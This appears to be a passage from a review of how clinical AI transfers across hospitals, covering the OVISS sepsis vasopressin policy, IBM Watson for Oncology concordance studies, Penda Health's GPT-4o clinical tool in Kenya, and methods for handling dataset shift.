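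Kalimouttou and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate that the rule's reward would be 31 points higher than clinicians' in the validation data (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). For the 628 UCSF patients held out of training, the estimated advantage was 15 points, with an interval of −48 to 129, so the rule had no clear advantage in its home hospitals, perhaps because the sample was small.

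They also compared hours in which clinicians had acted as the rule advised with hours in which they had not. After adjustment for differences between patients, agreement with the rule was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). For a patient with a 40% risk of death, this would mean a risk of about 35%. Agreement was also associated with much lower odds of needing a kidney machine (odds ratio 0.47), but not with any difference in the odds of needing a ventilator.

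### What the reward pays for

According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal by an outside reviewer, the program loses 20 reward points if the patient dies and gains one for each hour of survival. It gains three if the SOFA score falls within six hours, and one each for a fall in lactate, a fall in norepinephrine and a return of low blood pressure to at least 65 mmHg.

Vasopressin can earn several of these points directly. It raises blood pressure, which lets nurses reduce norepinephrine. The original SOFA score grades circulation partly by the norepinephrine dose and does not count vasopressin, so a patient whose norepinephrine dose falls from 0.12 to 0.08 drops a grade even if they are no less ill. That change could earn four points, or five if the patient's blood pressure had been low. This may be one reason the rule advised vasopressin for nearly everyone.

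The Bottom Line's reviewer also objects that the reward gives a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours the same survival points as one who dies there after 44 hours. A death deducts only 20 points, and 44 − 20 = 24. The reviewer adds that the training method could, without penalty, choose an action clinicians had never taken in a given state.

The results depended on these choices. Kalimouttou and colleagues no longer found a statistically significant benefit when they gave every short-term goal the same weight, or when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps. When they made later rewards count for less, the odds ratio for death moved to 0.91, with an interval that included 1, meaning no effect. In Zhao's view, if small changes to a reward produce very different policies, the study has found a problem with how the reward was specified and has not identified the best policy.

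### Could something else explain the lower death rate?

Clinicians decide when to start vasopressin partly on information that the records lack. OVISS had no data on where the infection was or how soon a surgeon dealt with it. To see how much such gaps might matter, the team calculated an E-value. This is how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole result:

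E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1. When an outcome is common, researchers approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio. Here that is √0.81 = 0.9, which inverts to 1.11. The formula then gives 1.46, as the paper reports. An unrecorded factor could account for the result if it raised the risk of death by 46% and was 46% more common among patients whose care departed from the rule. Applying the formula to 0.91, the end of the confidence interval closer to no effect, gives about 1.27, so a weaker factor would be enough to make the result statistically uncertain. A doctor's unrecorded impression of how ill a patient is could plausibly be a factor that strong.

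When the team added features of the hospital and intensive care unit to its model, the odds ratio at UPMC became 0.87, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.01. The researchers described this as consistent with the main result. The direction is the same, but the interval now includes 1, so the result no longer rules out no effect.

Finally, they ran two comparisons that should have found no association. One tested whether following the rule predicted death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. They found no such association, but this check could not have caught the most worrying bias, because sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd hours than in even ones.

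The other compared actual care with a rule of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began for every patient. The odds ratio for death was 1.10 (interval 0.94 to 1.30). This is an odd choice for a comparison that should find no effect, since starting a drug at two hours is a real treatment, and one might expect the rule to show some benefit if starting early helps most patients.

### Why a change of hospital weakens the evidence

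Suppose clinicians at the hospital where a policy was learned agree with it on 90% of their hourly decisions. Over 20 decisions, about 12% of patient records will match the policy throughout (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). At another hospital, where clinicians agree with it 80% of the time, only about 1% will match (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). Out of 10,000 patients at each, that is about 1,200 complete matches at the first hospital and 115 at the second.

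The calculation assumes that each decision is independent of the last. In practice, a doctor who is waiting to start a drug may disagree with the policy for several hours in a row, so disagreements cluster in fewer patients and more records match the policy throughout than the calculation predicts. Many records still don't match. At UPMC, the rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients and clinicians gave it to 24%, so at least 63% of patients were recommended the drug but never got it. The same subtraction gives at least 69% for eICU and 40% for Boston. Those patients' records can't show what happens when staff follow the rule throughout.

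Even when doctors gave vasopressin to patients for whom the rule also advised it, they rarely gave it in the hour the rule recommended (338 of 2,362 patients, or 14%).

The team's odds ratio partly avoids this problem by comparing care hour by hour, so a record can contribute even if it doesn't match throughout. But the comparison still relies heavily on the few hours when clinicians made unusual choices. The Bottom Line explains that the statistical weights for these hours can become very large, and that the team capped them. A cap keeps a handful of patients from determining the result but introduces some bias. The reviewer wanted to know how many weights the team capped.

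The patients who do match may also be unusual for their hospital. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* notes that some hospitals require a central line, a catheter in a large vein, before vasopressin is given. At such a hospital, the patients who get it early may mostly be those who already had a line, for example after surgery. Their results would be of little use for predicting how a patient who arrives from the emergency department without a line would do. At a hospital with no such requirement, a different group of patients would get vasopressin early.

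### A policy changes the patients it sees

A model that predicts sepsis needs to stay accurate on the next hospital's patients. Zhao argues that a treatment policy has to meet a harder standard, because its own decisions change those patients' conditions and it has to remain reliable after those changes.

Suppose a hospital that relies on fluids adopts a Boston policy. At first, its patients resemble those in the local records. The policy then recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than local doctors would give. Four hours later, the patients have had little fluid and are on a high dose of vasopressor, a combination that few earlier patients at the hospital had. The policy's next recommendation then rests on little local evidence about how such patients respond, and a poor dose can make them even less like the patients in the records.

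Small departures add up over successive decisions. If each decision moves 5% of the remaining patients into a condition that the records barely cover, about 40% of patients will still be in well-covered conditions after 18 four-hour steps (0.95¹⁸ = 0.40). Testing the policy on old records does not measure this effect, because the local doctors made every decision in those records.

The same input can also mean different things at different hospitals. A norepinephrine dose of 0.1 usually suggests a moderately ill patient. In a patient who is also on vasopressin, the same dose may hide more severe shock. A program trained at a hospital where few patients get both drugs could misclassify that patient as recovering.

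The OVISS figures for UPMC show how far a hospital might depart from its recorded practice. Clinicians there started vasopressin in 1,522 patients, about a quarter of them (some 380) at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 or less. Under the rule, about 2,700 patients would have started it at such doses. For most of them, UPMC has only a few hundred precedents, and doctors selected those earlier patients for their own reasons.

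Zhao uses how far a policy departs from local practice as a measure of how much of the policy remains untested. By that measure, the same vasopressin rule is less tested at UPMC than in Boston, where clinicians already gave the drug to nearly half of these patients.

OVISS is less exposed to this problem than the AI Clinician because it makes only one change to a patient's treatment. The AI Clinician recommends new doses every four hours, and each recommendation depends on the effects of the last. But doctors who follow the OVISS rule would still have to adjust norepinephrine and fluids for many patients they would previously have treated without vasopressin.

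### A real effect or a shared bias?

In OVISS, following the learned rule was associated with fewer deaths in all three outside sets of records, even though clinicians' habits differed greatly between them. A result caused by a quirk of one hospital should have disappeared elsewhere. The simplest explanation is that earlier vasopressin helps patients.

Other observational studies also link earlier vasopressin to fewer deaths. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 5,837 patients with septic shock at 20 South Korean hospitals. Patients who started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.5 or more died more often than those who started below 0.25, according to the summary *Early Vasopressin Administration in Septic Shock*. White, Costa-Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients*, used the records of 3,105 patients to imitate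 a randomised trial. They estimated that 18.5% of patients would die in intensive care within 30 days with early vasopressin and 19.3% without it. This difference of 0.8 percentage points, if correct, is a real benefit, but much smaller than an odds ratio of 0.81 suggests.

But testing at more hospitals will not expose a bias that all of them share. Doctors everywhere tend to add vasopressin late, when a patient keeps getting worse on norepinephrine. These patients are already on high doses of norepinephrine when they start vasopressin because they are deteriorating, and many die for the same reason. Similarly, staff don't start vasopressin for patients on comfort care, so their care departs from the rule, and they die. The exclusions that The Bottom Line lists for OVISS would not remove such patients.

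de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, found a similar pattern for a different rule. One hospital's protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 and to withhold it below that dose. Among 155 patients, 31% of those treated according to the protocol died, compared with 53% of the others. Following a sensible rule may partly be a sign of a straightforward patient or a well-run shift, whatever the rule is. The study doesn't directly contradict OVISS, however. In two-thirds of the departures from the protocol, doctors had withheld vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses, where the OVISS rule would often have advised it too.

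Randomised trials can separate the two explanations because chance decides who gets the drug early. Ahn and colleagues pooled five such trials and found no significant reduction in deaths with early vasopressin, but fewer patients needed kidney machines. This matches the direction of the OVISS kidney result and suggests that part of what the program learned may be real.

A larger trial has since tested the timing directly. Intermountain Health, a Utah hospital group, planned to enrol 2,050 patients at 13 hospitals, according to the registry record on Syfrah (2024). Each hospital alternated monthly between recommending vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 and at 0.4. Because every hospital used both strategies, differences in local practice could not easily favour either one. Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) reported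 that earlier treatment did not improve survival.

A trial of that size can't rule out a small benefit. With about 1,025 patients in each group and a death rate of 30%, chance alone could shift the difference between the groups' death rates by four percentage points either way. The trial could not reliably detect the 0.9-point benefit that White and colleagues estimated, though it would probably detect one of five points. It also compared two fixed thresholds, whereas the OVISS rule is based on each patient's lactate, organ score and time in shock. Choosing the right patients for early vasopressin could help even if giving it early to everyone does not.

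Anyone who makes that defence has to give up the simplest lesson doctors drew from OVISS. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor interviewed by CHEST Physician, said the study showed that patients do better when vasopressin starts earlier, not that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians. The Intermountain result now counts against the claim about earlier vasopressin, at least for survival.

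The Boston-trained policies' preference for vasopressors over fluids also lacks clear support. The ARISE FLUIDS trial (2026) compared early vasopressors and less fluid with giving more fluid first. A clinician commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal noted that more patients in the vasopressor group had died by days 28 and 90, though the difference was not statistically significant. The trial did not test the AI Clinician, because the program tailors doses to each patient, but it gives no reason to trust the program's average shift toward more vasopressors and less fluid.

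For deaths, the trial results so far are more consistent with a bias shared between hospitals than with a large real effect. Agreement between hospitals cannot replace a trial, but it still has some value, because a policy that failed on another hospital's records would be a poor candidate for one.

### Has any of these policies guided care?

None of the sepsis policies in this section has yet guided patients' treatment in a published study. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?*, Otten, Jagesar and colleagues reviewed 36 papers on reinforcement learning in intensive care published up to March 2022. Every paper reported, based on old records, that its program outperformed clinicians. Only six went beyond building a model to validating one. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high in all 36 papers, mainly because of how the programs were evaluated,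 and found no study that showed better outcomes for patients.

Little had changed by 2026. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* still names lack of readiness for clinical use as the main limitation, and advises treating most such recommendations as hypotheses to test. However, Frost and colleagues found three human trials among the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, so learned policies can be tested on patients.

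Of the sepsis programs, the AI Clinician has come closest to use in patient care. When its developers introduced it, they planned to test it in British hospitals, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. They have since connected it to live hospital records, but have shown its recommendations only to doctors who were off duty. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment with AI Clinician advice in 24 patient scenarios. Such experiments can show whether advice changes what doctors prescribe, but not whether patients benefit.

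The next step is a study in which senior doctors will use the program on bedside computers in four London intensive care units. The study has a target of 64 participants and was not yet enrolling, according to a 2026 copy of ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*. It will exclude patients who are not receiving full treatment, which should keep comfort care from distorting the results. It will test whether the system works in a busy unit, before a larger randomised trial measures outcomes.

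The OVISS researchers also plan to use their program in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. A hospital could test a learned policy by adapting the method of a Cleveland Clinic pilot, described in FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, which uses Epic's records software to randomly assign about 300 patients to early or standard vasopressin. The pilot compares norepinephrine thresholds and does not use a learned policy itself.

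The known failures of learned treatment policies come from patient records and simulations. In a study of records, one program recommended less treatment as lactate rose, and in simulations, some policies dosed insulin worse than a simulated clinician. No borrowed sepsis policy has directed care, so the lack of reports of harm to patients is not evidence that these policies are safe.

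## What happens when one institution's expert advice is used in other countries?

The treatment policies described so far unintentionally reflected a hospital's habits because they were learned from its records. With IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that suggested cancer treatments, this was deliberate. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York taught it how they would treat particular kinds of patient, and IBM sold it to hospitals around the world. Doctors in several countries then compared its advice with their own.

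### How Watson for Oncology worked

A nurse or doctor typed in the details of a case, and within a minute Watson for Oncology listed possible treatments in green for "recommended", amber for "for consideration" or red for "not recommended". *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2018) describes the green treatments as Memorial Sloan Kettering's preferred approach and the amber ones as alternatives supported by evidence.

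By the end of 2015, IBM had fed the program nearly 15 million pages of medical text. But *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine* cautions that the program's recommendations came from the New York doctors, who told it how to treat patients with given characteristics, and not from that text. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) explain in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions* that the program searched the literature for articles that matched a case and linked them to each treatment option. It also drew on American guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network.

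IBM told Gizmodo in 2018 that 230 hospitals were using Watson for Oncology, which covered 13 cancers and had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020) report in *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* that the program reached China in March 2017 and was later used in more than 70 institutions there.

### How often did local doctors agree?

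Many hospitals take difficult cases to a tumour board, a group of cancer specialists who meet regularly to decide on treatment. To test Watson, researchers entered the details of past patients and checked whether the treatment local doctors had chosen was on its list. IBM described an early test of this kind at Manipal Hospitals in India. Lee and colleagues ran one for colon cancer at Gil Medical Center in South Korea, and *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) reports one for advanced stomach cancer at the same hospital. Yao and colleagues studied advanced lung cancer in Beijing.

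| Study | Cancer | Patients | Local choice was green | Local choice was green or amber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipal, India | Breast | 638 | Not given | 73%, then 90% after a second review |
| Lee and colleagues, South Korea | Colon | 656 | 48.9% | Not the focus |
| Choi and colleagues, South Korea | Advanced stomach | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Yao and colleagues, China | Advanced lung | 165 | 3% | 73.3% |

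The agreement rate depends heavily on what counts as agreement. For the Korean stomach patients, it more than doubles when amber options are included. The review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* found that agreement ranged from 23% to 96% across 26 studies of Watson, and some of that range must come from differences in how each team counted.

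The Indian figure, which IBM publicised most, needs particular care. It was reasonable for the tumour board to review its past decisions, because they were up to two years old and Watson's recommendations were based on 2016 knowledge. But the board reviewed only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, so the review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

According to ecancer, agreement was nearly 80% for breast cancers that had not spread and 45% for those that had. Those two groups include every patient, so the overall rate can't be 90% if agreement was counted the same way. The lower figures probably come from the board's original decisions or from a stricter definition of agreement.

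### Why they disagreed

Some treatments were available in only one of the two countries. In Beijing, 28 of the 44 disagreements involved icotinib or nedaplatin, two cancer drugs that China had approved and the United States had not. When Yao and colleagues counted each as equivalent to a similar drug that Watson included, agreement rose from 73.3% to 90.3%. Watson's green options also included newer drugs that Chinese regulators had not yet approved when the patients needed treatment, which is largely why only five of the 165 patients had received a green option.

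Cost had a similar effect. In the Korean stomach study, three patients turned down a drug that the national insurance system did not cover. In another 11 cases of metastatic cancer, the doctors chose different drug combinations from the ones Watson recommended, and Choi and colleagues note that the insurance did not cover several of Watson's combinations. *Artificial intelligence for strengthening healthcare systems in low- and middle-income countries* reports that doctors elsewhere found some of Watson's suggestions too aggressive or inconvenient for the patient.

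Half of the 38 disagreements in the stomach cancer study came from differences in national practice. After surgery, the Korean team gave 19 patients only S-1, a drug combination. Watson recommended chemotherapy with radiation for 13 of them and a different pair of drugs for the other six. S-1 is routine in Korea but not in the United States. Stomach cancer is much more common in Korea and patients there live longer, so the Korean doctors had good reason to trust their own approach. However, the better survival does not prove that S-1 is the cause.

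The patients also differed, mainly in age. Lee and colleagues found agreement of only 20.2% among colon cancer patients aged 70 or over, compared with 63.8% among younger ones. In Beijing, nine lung cancer patients received one chemotherapy drug where Watson advised two. Yao and colleagues explain that some patients who seemed fit on paper were about 80, and their doctors doubted they could tolerate both drugs. It is hard to say how much of this is due to frailer patients and how much to more cautious doctors.

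Plain errors were rarer in these studies. Choi and colleagues describe a patient whose cancer had returned after responding well to a drug combination called FOLFOX. The Korean team wanted to use FOLFOX again, but Watson recommended something else because it had not accounted for the earlier response, an error that an updated drug list would not fix.

In most of these studies, the doctors who made the original choices, or their colleagues, also explained the disagreements. They would tend to attribute a disagreement to different circumstances where an outsider might think the original choice was a mistake.

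### Agreement and correctness

Suwanvecho and colleagues tried to avoid this problem at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. They paired the treatment each patient had received with Watson's green option, which gave 313 pairs for breast, colon, lung and rectal cancer. The two treatments were identical in 166 pairs. A panel of the hospital's cancer specialists then judged the other 147 without knowing which option came from Watson.

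| The panel's verdict on pairs that differed | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both acceptable | 53 |
| Only the hospital's choice acceptable | 47 |
| Only Watson's option acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

More than a third of the 147 differences between Watson and the doctors were between two acceptable treatments, and in 19 the doctors would have done better to follow Watson. An ordinary agreement study would have reported 53% agreement and treated all the differences alike. If the hospital had always used Watson's option, the number of unacceptable treatments would have risen from 47 to 75. If its doctors had somehow picked the better option every time, the number would have fallen to 28, which would have been impossible if Watson had always agreed with them.

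Matching choices can also be wrong. The panel did not review the 166 pairs with matching choices, but it rejected both options in 28 of the pairs it did review. In one case of rectal cancer, both treatments were out of date by the time the panel met. Some of the matching pairs probably had the same problem.

The Bangkok study of Watson measured local acceptance more than correctness. Treatments counted as "acceptable" if they were consistent with the hospital's own practices, so a better treatment that the hospital had not adopted could have been rated unacceptable. The study also excluded cases where Watson's options were unavailable in Thailand, which removed a major cause of disagreement. IBM funded the study, and several of the researchers worked for the company.

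The Dutch study *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* compared Watson with decision trees built from the national colorectal cancer guidelines, rather than with local doctors' decisions. Agreement varied considerably from case to case. A national guideline depends less on one hospital's habits, but it still reflects one country's judgement.

*Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that, among 175 Chinese patients, those whose doctors had agreed with Watson lived longer. But agreement in such studies is generally lower for older patients and advanced cancers, so the patients in disputed cases may have been sicker to begin with, which would make survival a poor test of Watson's advice. The vasopressin studies had the same weakness.

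### The 2018 reports and the end of the product

Fierce Biotech's *Study: IBM Watson agrees with cancer docs on treatment options 90% of the time* quotes Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, on the Indian results. Norden said the 90% agreement rate validated the system as useful, though the study was not designed to prove either the machine or the doctors right.

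Norden's internal presentations in 2017 were much less favourable. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) revealed that the slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" that IBM's specialists and customers had found. The slides attributed the problems largely to how IBM engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors had trained the program. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* adds that the training used a small number of "synthetic" cases, meaning invented patients.

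Only one or two doctors supplied Watson's recommendations for each type of cancer, according to a summary by Best Practice AI. If so, hospitals abroad were sometimes comparing their tumour boards' decisions with the preferences of one or two people rather than those of a whole hospital. The summary also describes a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, for whom Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab. Bevacizumab's label warns against giving it to patients with severe bleeding, so the advice would be wrong in New York as well as in Bangkok.

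IBM replied that it had improved the program through 11 software releases over the previous year, which included national guidelines for several cancers. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the unsafe recommendations came up while IBM was testing the system, according to the Advisory Board (2018). Morris (2018) reported that no patients had been harmed. Testing is meant to find such errors, so the replies are reasonable, but they aren't evidence that the program helped patients. Choi and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had shown a survival benefit for advanced stomach cancer. In 2022 IBM sold much of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

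### Giving a language model the local protocol

Large language models learn from text that includes medical books, papers and websites. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of this material comes from high-income health systems. A model's advice may therefore suit the diseases, tests and drugs that are common there. This gives a clinic in another country much the same problem as Watson did, although nobody chose the model's leanings in the way the New York doctors chose Watson's.

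Unlike Watson's customers, a clinic that uses a language model can adapt it to local protocols without retraining it, by adding those protocols to the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with each case.

Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested this approach in patient care. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda had already built written protocols into its software. In 2019 and 2020 it added simple reminders for some common conditions, and within a year adherence to guidelines rose from the national level of about 40% to more than 90%. But the reminders covered only a few conditions, and clinicians still made many errors in diagnosis and treatment.

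Penda's newer tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check each visit as the clinician types. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda adapted it. The prompt summarises clinical guidelines, describes the clinics and gives examples of problems that deserve a green, yellow or red response. A green response needs no action, and a yellow one is optional to read. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can still reject the advice.

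Many of the changes concerned workflow. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and it was awkward to take back, so the check now runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record. Penda also rewrote the prompt because early versions called for tests that the clinics did not have and more medical history than staff normally took. Slow responses were also a problem, as they had been for eye screening in Thailand, until engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

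Penda also changed its clinicians' habits to suit the tool. Some had been writing up visits after the patient had collected the medicine, so managers coached them to write during the visit.

### Fewer errors in the notes

In early 2025 Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at 15 clinics access to the tool. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, looked for errors in the notes from a random sample of 5,666. The error rates below follow from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report for the main study period:

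| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The tool had a much smaller effect during the first month, when Penda had trained clinicians to use it but was not yet coaching them to act on its advice. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then shared success stories and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to about 20%. It stayed at about 40% among clinicians without the tool, for whom the software ran silently.

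The reviewers saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. Pairs of reviewers agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. Only 29 of the 108 reviewers came from Kenya. The others knew what resources the clinics had but may have applied some standards from elsewhere, so foreign norms could have entered through the scoring as well as through the model. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

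When called about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they had not improved, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the call.

Whether patients look for care elsewhere can also be a poor guide to the quality of the care they received. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they had got the medicine they felt they needed.

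### The later randomised trial

Between April and July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues ran a trial to measure patient outcomes, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics. Research assistants phoned patients three and 14 days after the visit and lost touch with only about 1% of them. One clinical officer in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. Across the trial, however, the tool did not clearly reduce treatment failure, which included unresolved symptoms, emergency care and missed diagnoses within 14 days.

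Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool but only 9% in the group without it. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

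The notes improved again, this time as judged by six family doctors registered and experienced in Kenya. The doctors also assessed the advice behind 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% of it as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. These ratings are the most direct evidence that a language model can give suitable advice in a setting unlike the one most of its training text describes. However, the sample could not include dangerous plans that the tool had failed to flag. The trial found no serious harm caused by the tool but was too small to rule out rare harms.

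Clinicians followed the red-alert advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. They gave antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever when they had the tool and 79% when they did not, and the share of these patients treated correctly was no higher with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that giving antibiotics for fever may be too ingrained for an alert to change. Neither Penda study checked the tool's antibiotic advice against laboratory data on which drugs local bacteria resist.

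Even after the tool was given the local protocol, some clinicians surveyed after the 2025 study wanted it to reflect Kenyan guidelines better, and named meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure as problem areas. Others asked for advice that used locally available drugs. Korom and colleagues thought the local instructions had helped, but neither study compared the tool with a version that lacked them. The results therefore can't separate the effect of the Kenyan guidelines from that of the model, the alerts and the coaching.

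Penda was also an unusually favourable place to try this. It had years of experience with such software, controlled its own prompt and regularly audited its clinicians' work. A rural or public clinic that copied the tool would have to rewrite the prompt to fit its own drugs and tests, and might have nobody to do it. Newer models than GPT-4o may need less correction, but they would still need a list of what the clinic's pharmacy stocks.

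## Which methods help a model carry over, and how well do they work?

Penda adapted its language model by writing instructions for it. A sepsis model trained on hospital records can't process written instructions, so anyone moving it to another hospital has to change its inputs, training or scores, or withhold its predictions in some cases.

### Leaving out what varies

One approach is to remove whatever depends on local practice. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018) begin with a selection diagram on which the developer marks what differs between hospitals. Their example is a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Doctors also prescribe aspirin to smokers, who are at higher risk of heart disease and lung cancer. Prescribing habits vary between hospitals, and the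 records don't show who smokes.

An ordinary model uses aspirin in two ways. It allows for aspirin hiding pain, which happens everywhere, and it treats aspirin as a sign of smoking, which works only where doctors prescribe it mainly to smokers. Deleting aspirin from the inputs isn't enough, because the meaning of chest pain still depends on who is taking aspirin. Deleting both inputs would give every patient the same risk. Subbaswamy and colleagues instead keep the effect on pain and cut the link with smoking:

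P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

The model calculates the same product for patients without cancer, then scales the two products to add up to 100%. In an invented example, 10% of all patients have lung cancer. Among aspirin users, 40% of those with cancer and 10% of those without it have chest pain. At the training hospital, most aspirin users smoke, and 20% of them have cancer. An ordinary model trained there correctly gives an aspirin user with chest pain a 50% risk of cancer. At a hospital that prescribes aspirin regardless of smoking, the correct risk is 31%. The formula gives 31% at both hospitals, which is too low for the training hospital.

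In the paper's simulations, ordinary regression made the smallest errors near the training conditions, but its errors grew quickly as conditions changed, while those of the stable method stayed level. The paper's test on real data used bicycle rentals in different seasons, and the stable method had the lowest error in three of eight cases.

Few developers could draw a complete diagram of a hospital. Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, used an algorithm to infer part of the diagram from records, then chose which differences to protect against. They predicted deaths among 24,787 intensive-care patients at three hospitals in one network. To create a known problem, they added a simulated input for whether laboratory tests took place in the morning or at night. Morning tests went with more deaths at Hospital 1, and night tests did at Hospital 3. They trained three kinds of model at Hospital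 1 and measured the AUROC at each hospital:

| Model | Inputs used | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores differences between hospitals | 18 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Protects against changes in test timing and type of admission | 13 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Protects against every difference found | 7 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Selective protection lowered performance by 0.05 at the training hospital and raised it by 0.01 to 0.02 at the others. The gain is small, given that the researchers had built a reversal into the data. They had also used records from all three hospitals to infer the diagram, so Hospitals 2 and 3 were not entirely new to the method. Protecting against everything gave the worst results at every hospital because it discarded too much useful information. For example, patients' bicarbonate levels may differ between hospitals because their treatment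 differs, and Subbaswamy and Saria argue that a risk score should respond to that.

*Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) casts doubt on the general idea that causes make safer inputs. Nastl and Hardt compared models on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education and other fields. Models that used every available input were always more accurate in new settings than models restricted to probable causes of the outcome. The restricted models also lost just as much accuracy when moved to a new setting.

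*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the "causal" inputs had different relationships to the outcome in different settings, and that the original study had not checked for this before choosing them. The full models also benefited from inputs that were stable without being causes. Fever, for example, doesn't cause sepsis but often accompanies it at any hospital. The reply defends stability as a goal, but it also means that developers can't choose inputs based only on whether they are causes. Deleting an input makes the most sense when there is a specific reason to expect its meaning to change, as with the measurement times that gave Pike's Boston-trained models no clear benefit elsewhere.

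### Training on many hospitals

If a lactate order reflects a clinician's worry at one hospital but is routine at another, a model trained on both should rely on it less. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning*, tested how much training on several hospitals helps, using 334,812 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, eICU, AmsterdamUMCdb and HiRID, a database from Bern University Hospital in Switzerland. They trained neural networks to predict death, kidney injury and sepsis. When they applied a model trained on one database to another, its AUROC sometimes fell by as much as 0.2.

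An earlier version of the paper, *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), gives figures for predicting sepsis in Boston:

| Training records | AUROC on Boston patients |
|---|---|
| eICU only | 0.769 |
| eICU, Amsterdam and Bern | 0.787 |
| Boston | 0.824 |

The last row shows that a better result than the eICU model's 0.769 was possible in Boston, so the model did not transfer perfectly, even though it scored higher there than on its own patients (0.749).

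Across the three tasks, a model trained on several databases usually did about as well at a new hospital as the best model trained on just one. This is useful because a hospital usually can't tell in advance which single-database model would suit it best. But pooling did not make up for information missing from all the training hospitals. Rockenschaub and colleagues conclude that good performance still depended on having "compatible hospitals" in the training data. For kidney injury in Bern, a model trained on the other three databases scored only 0.683.

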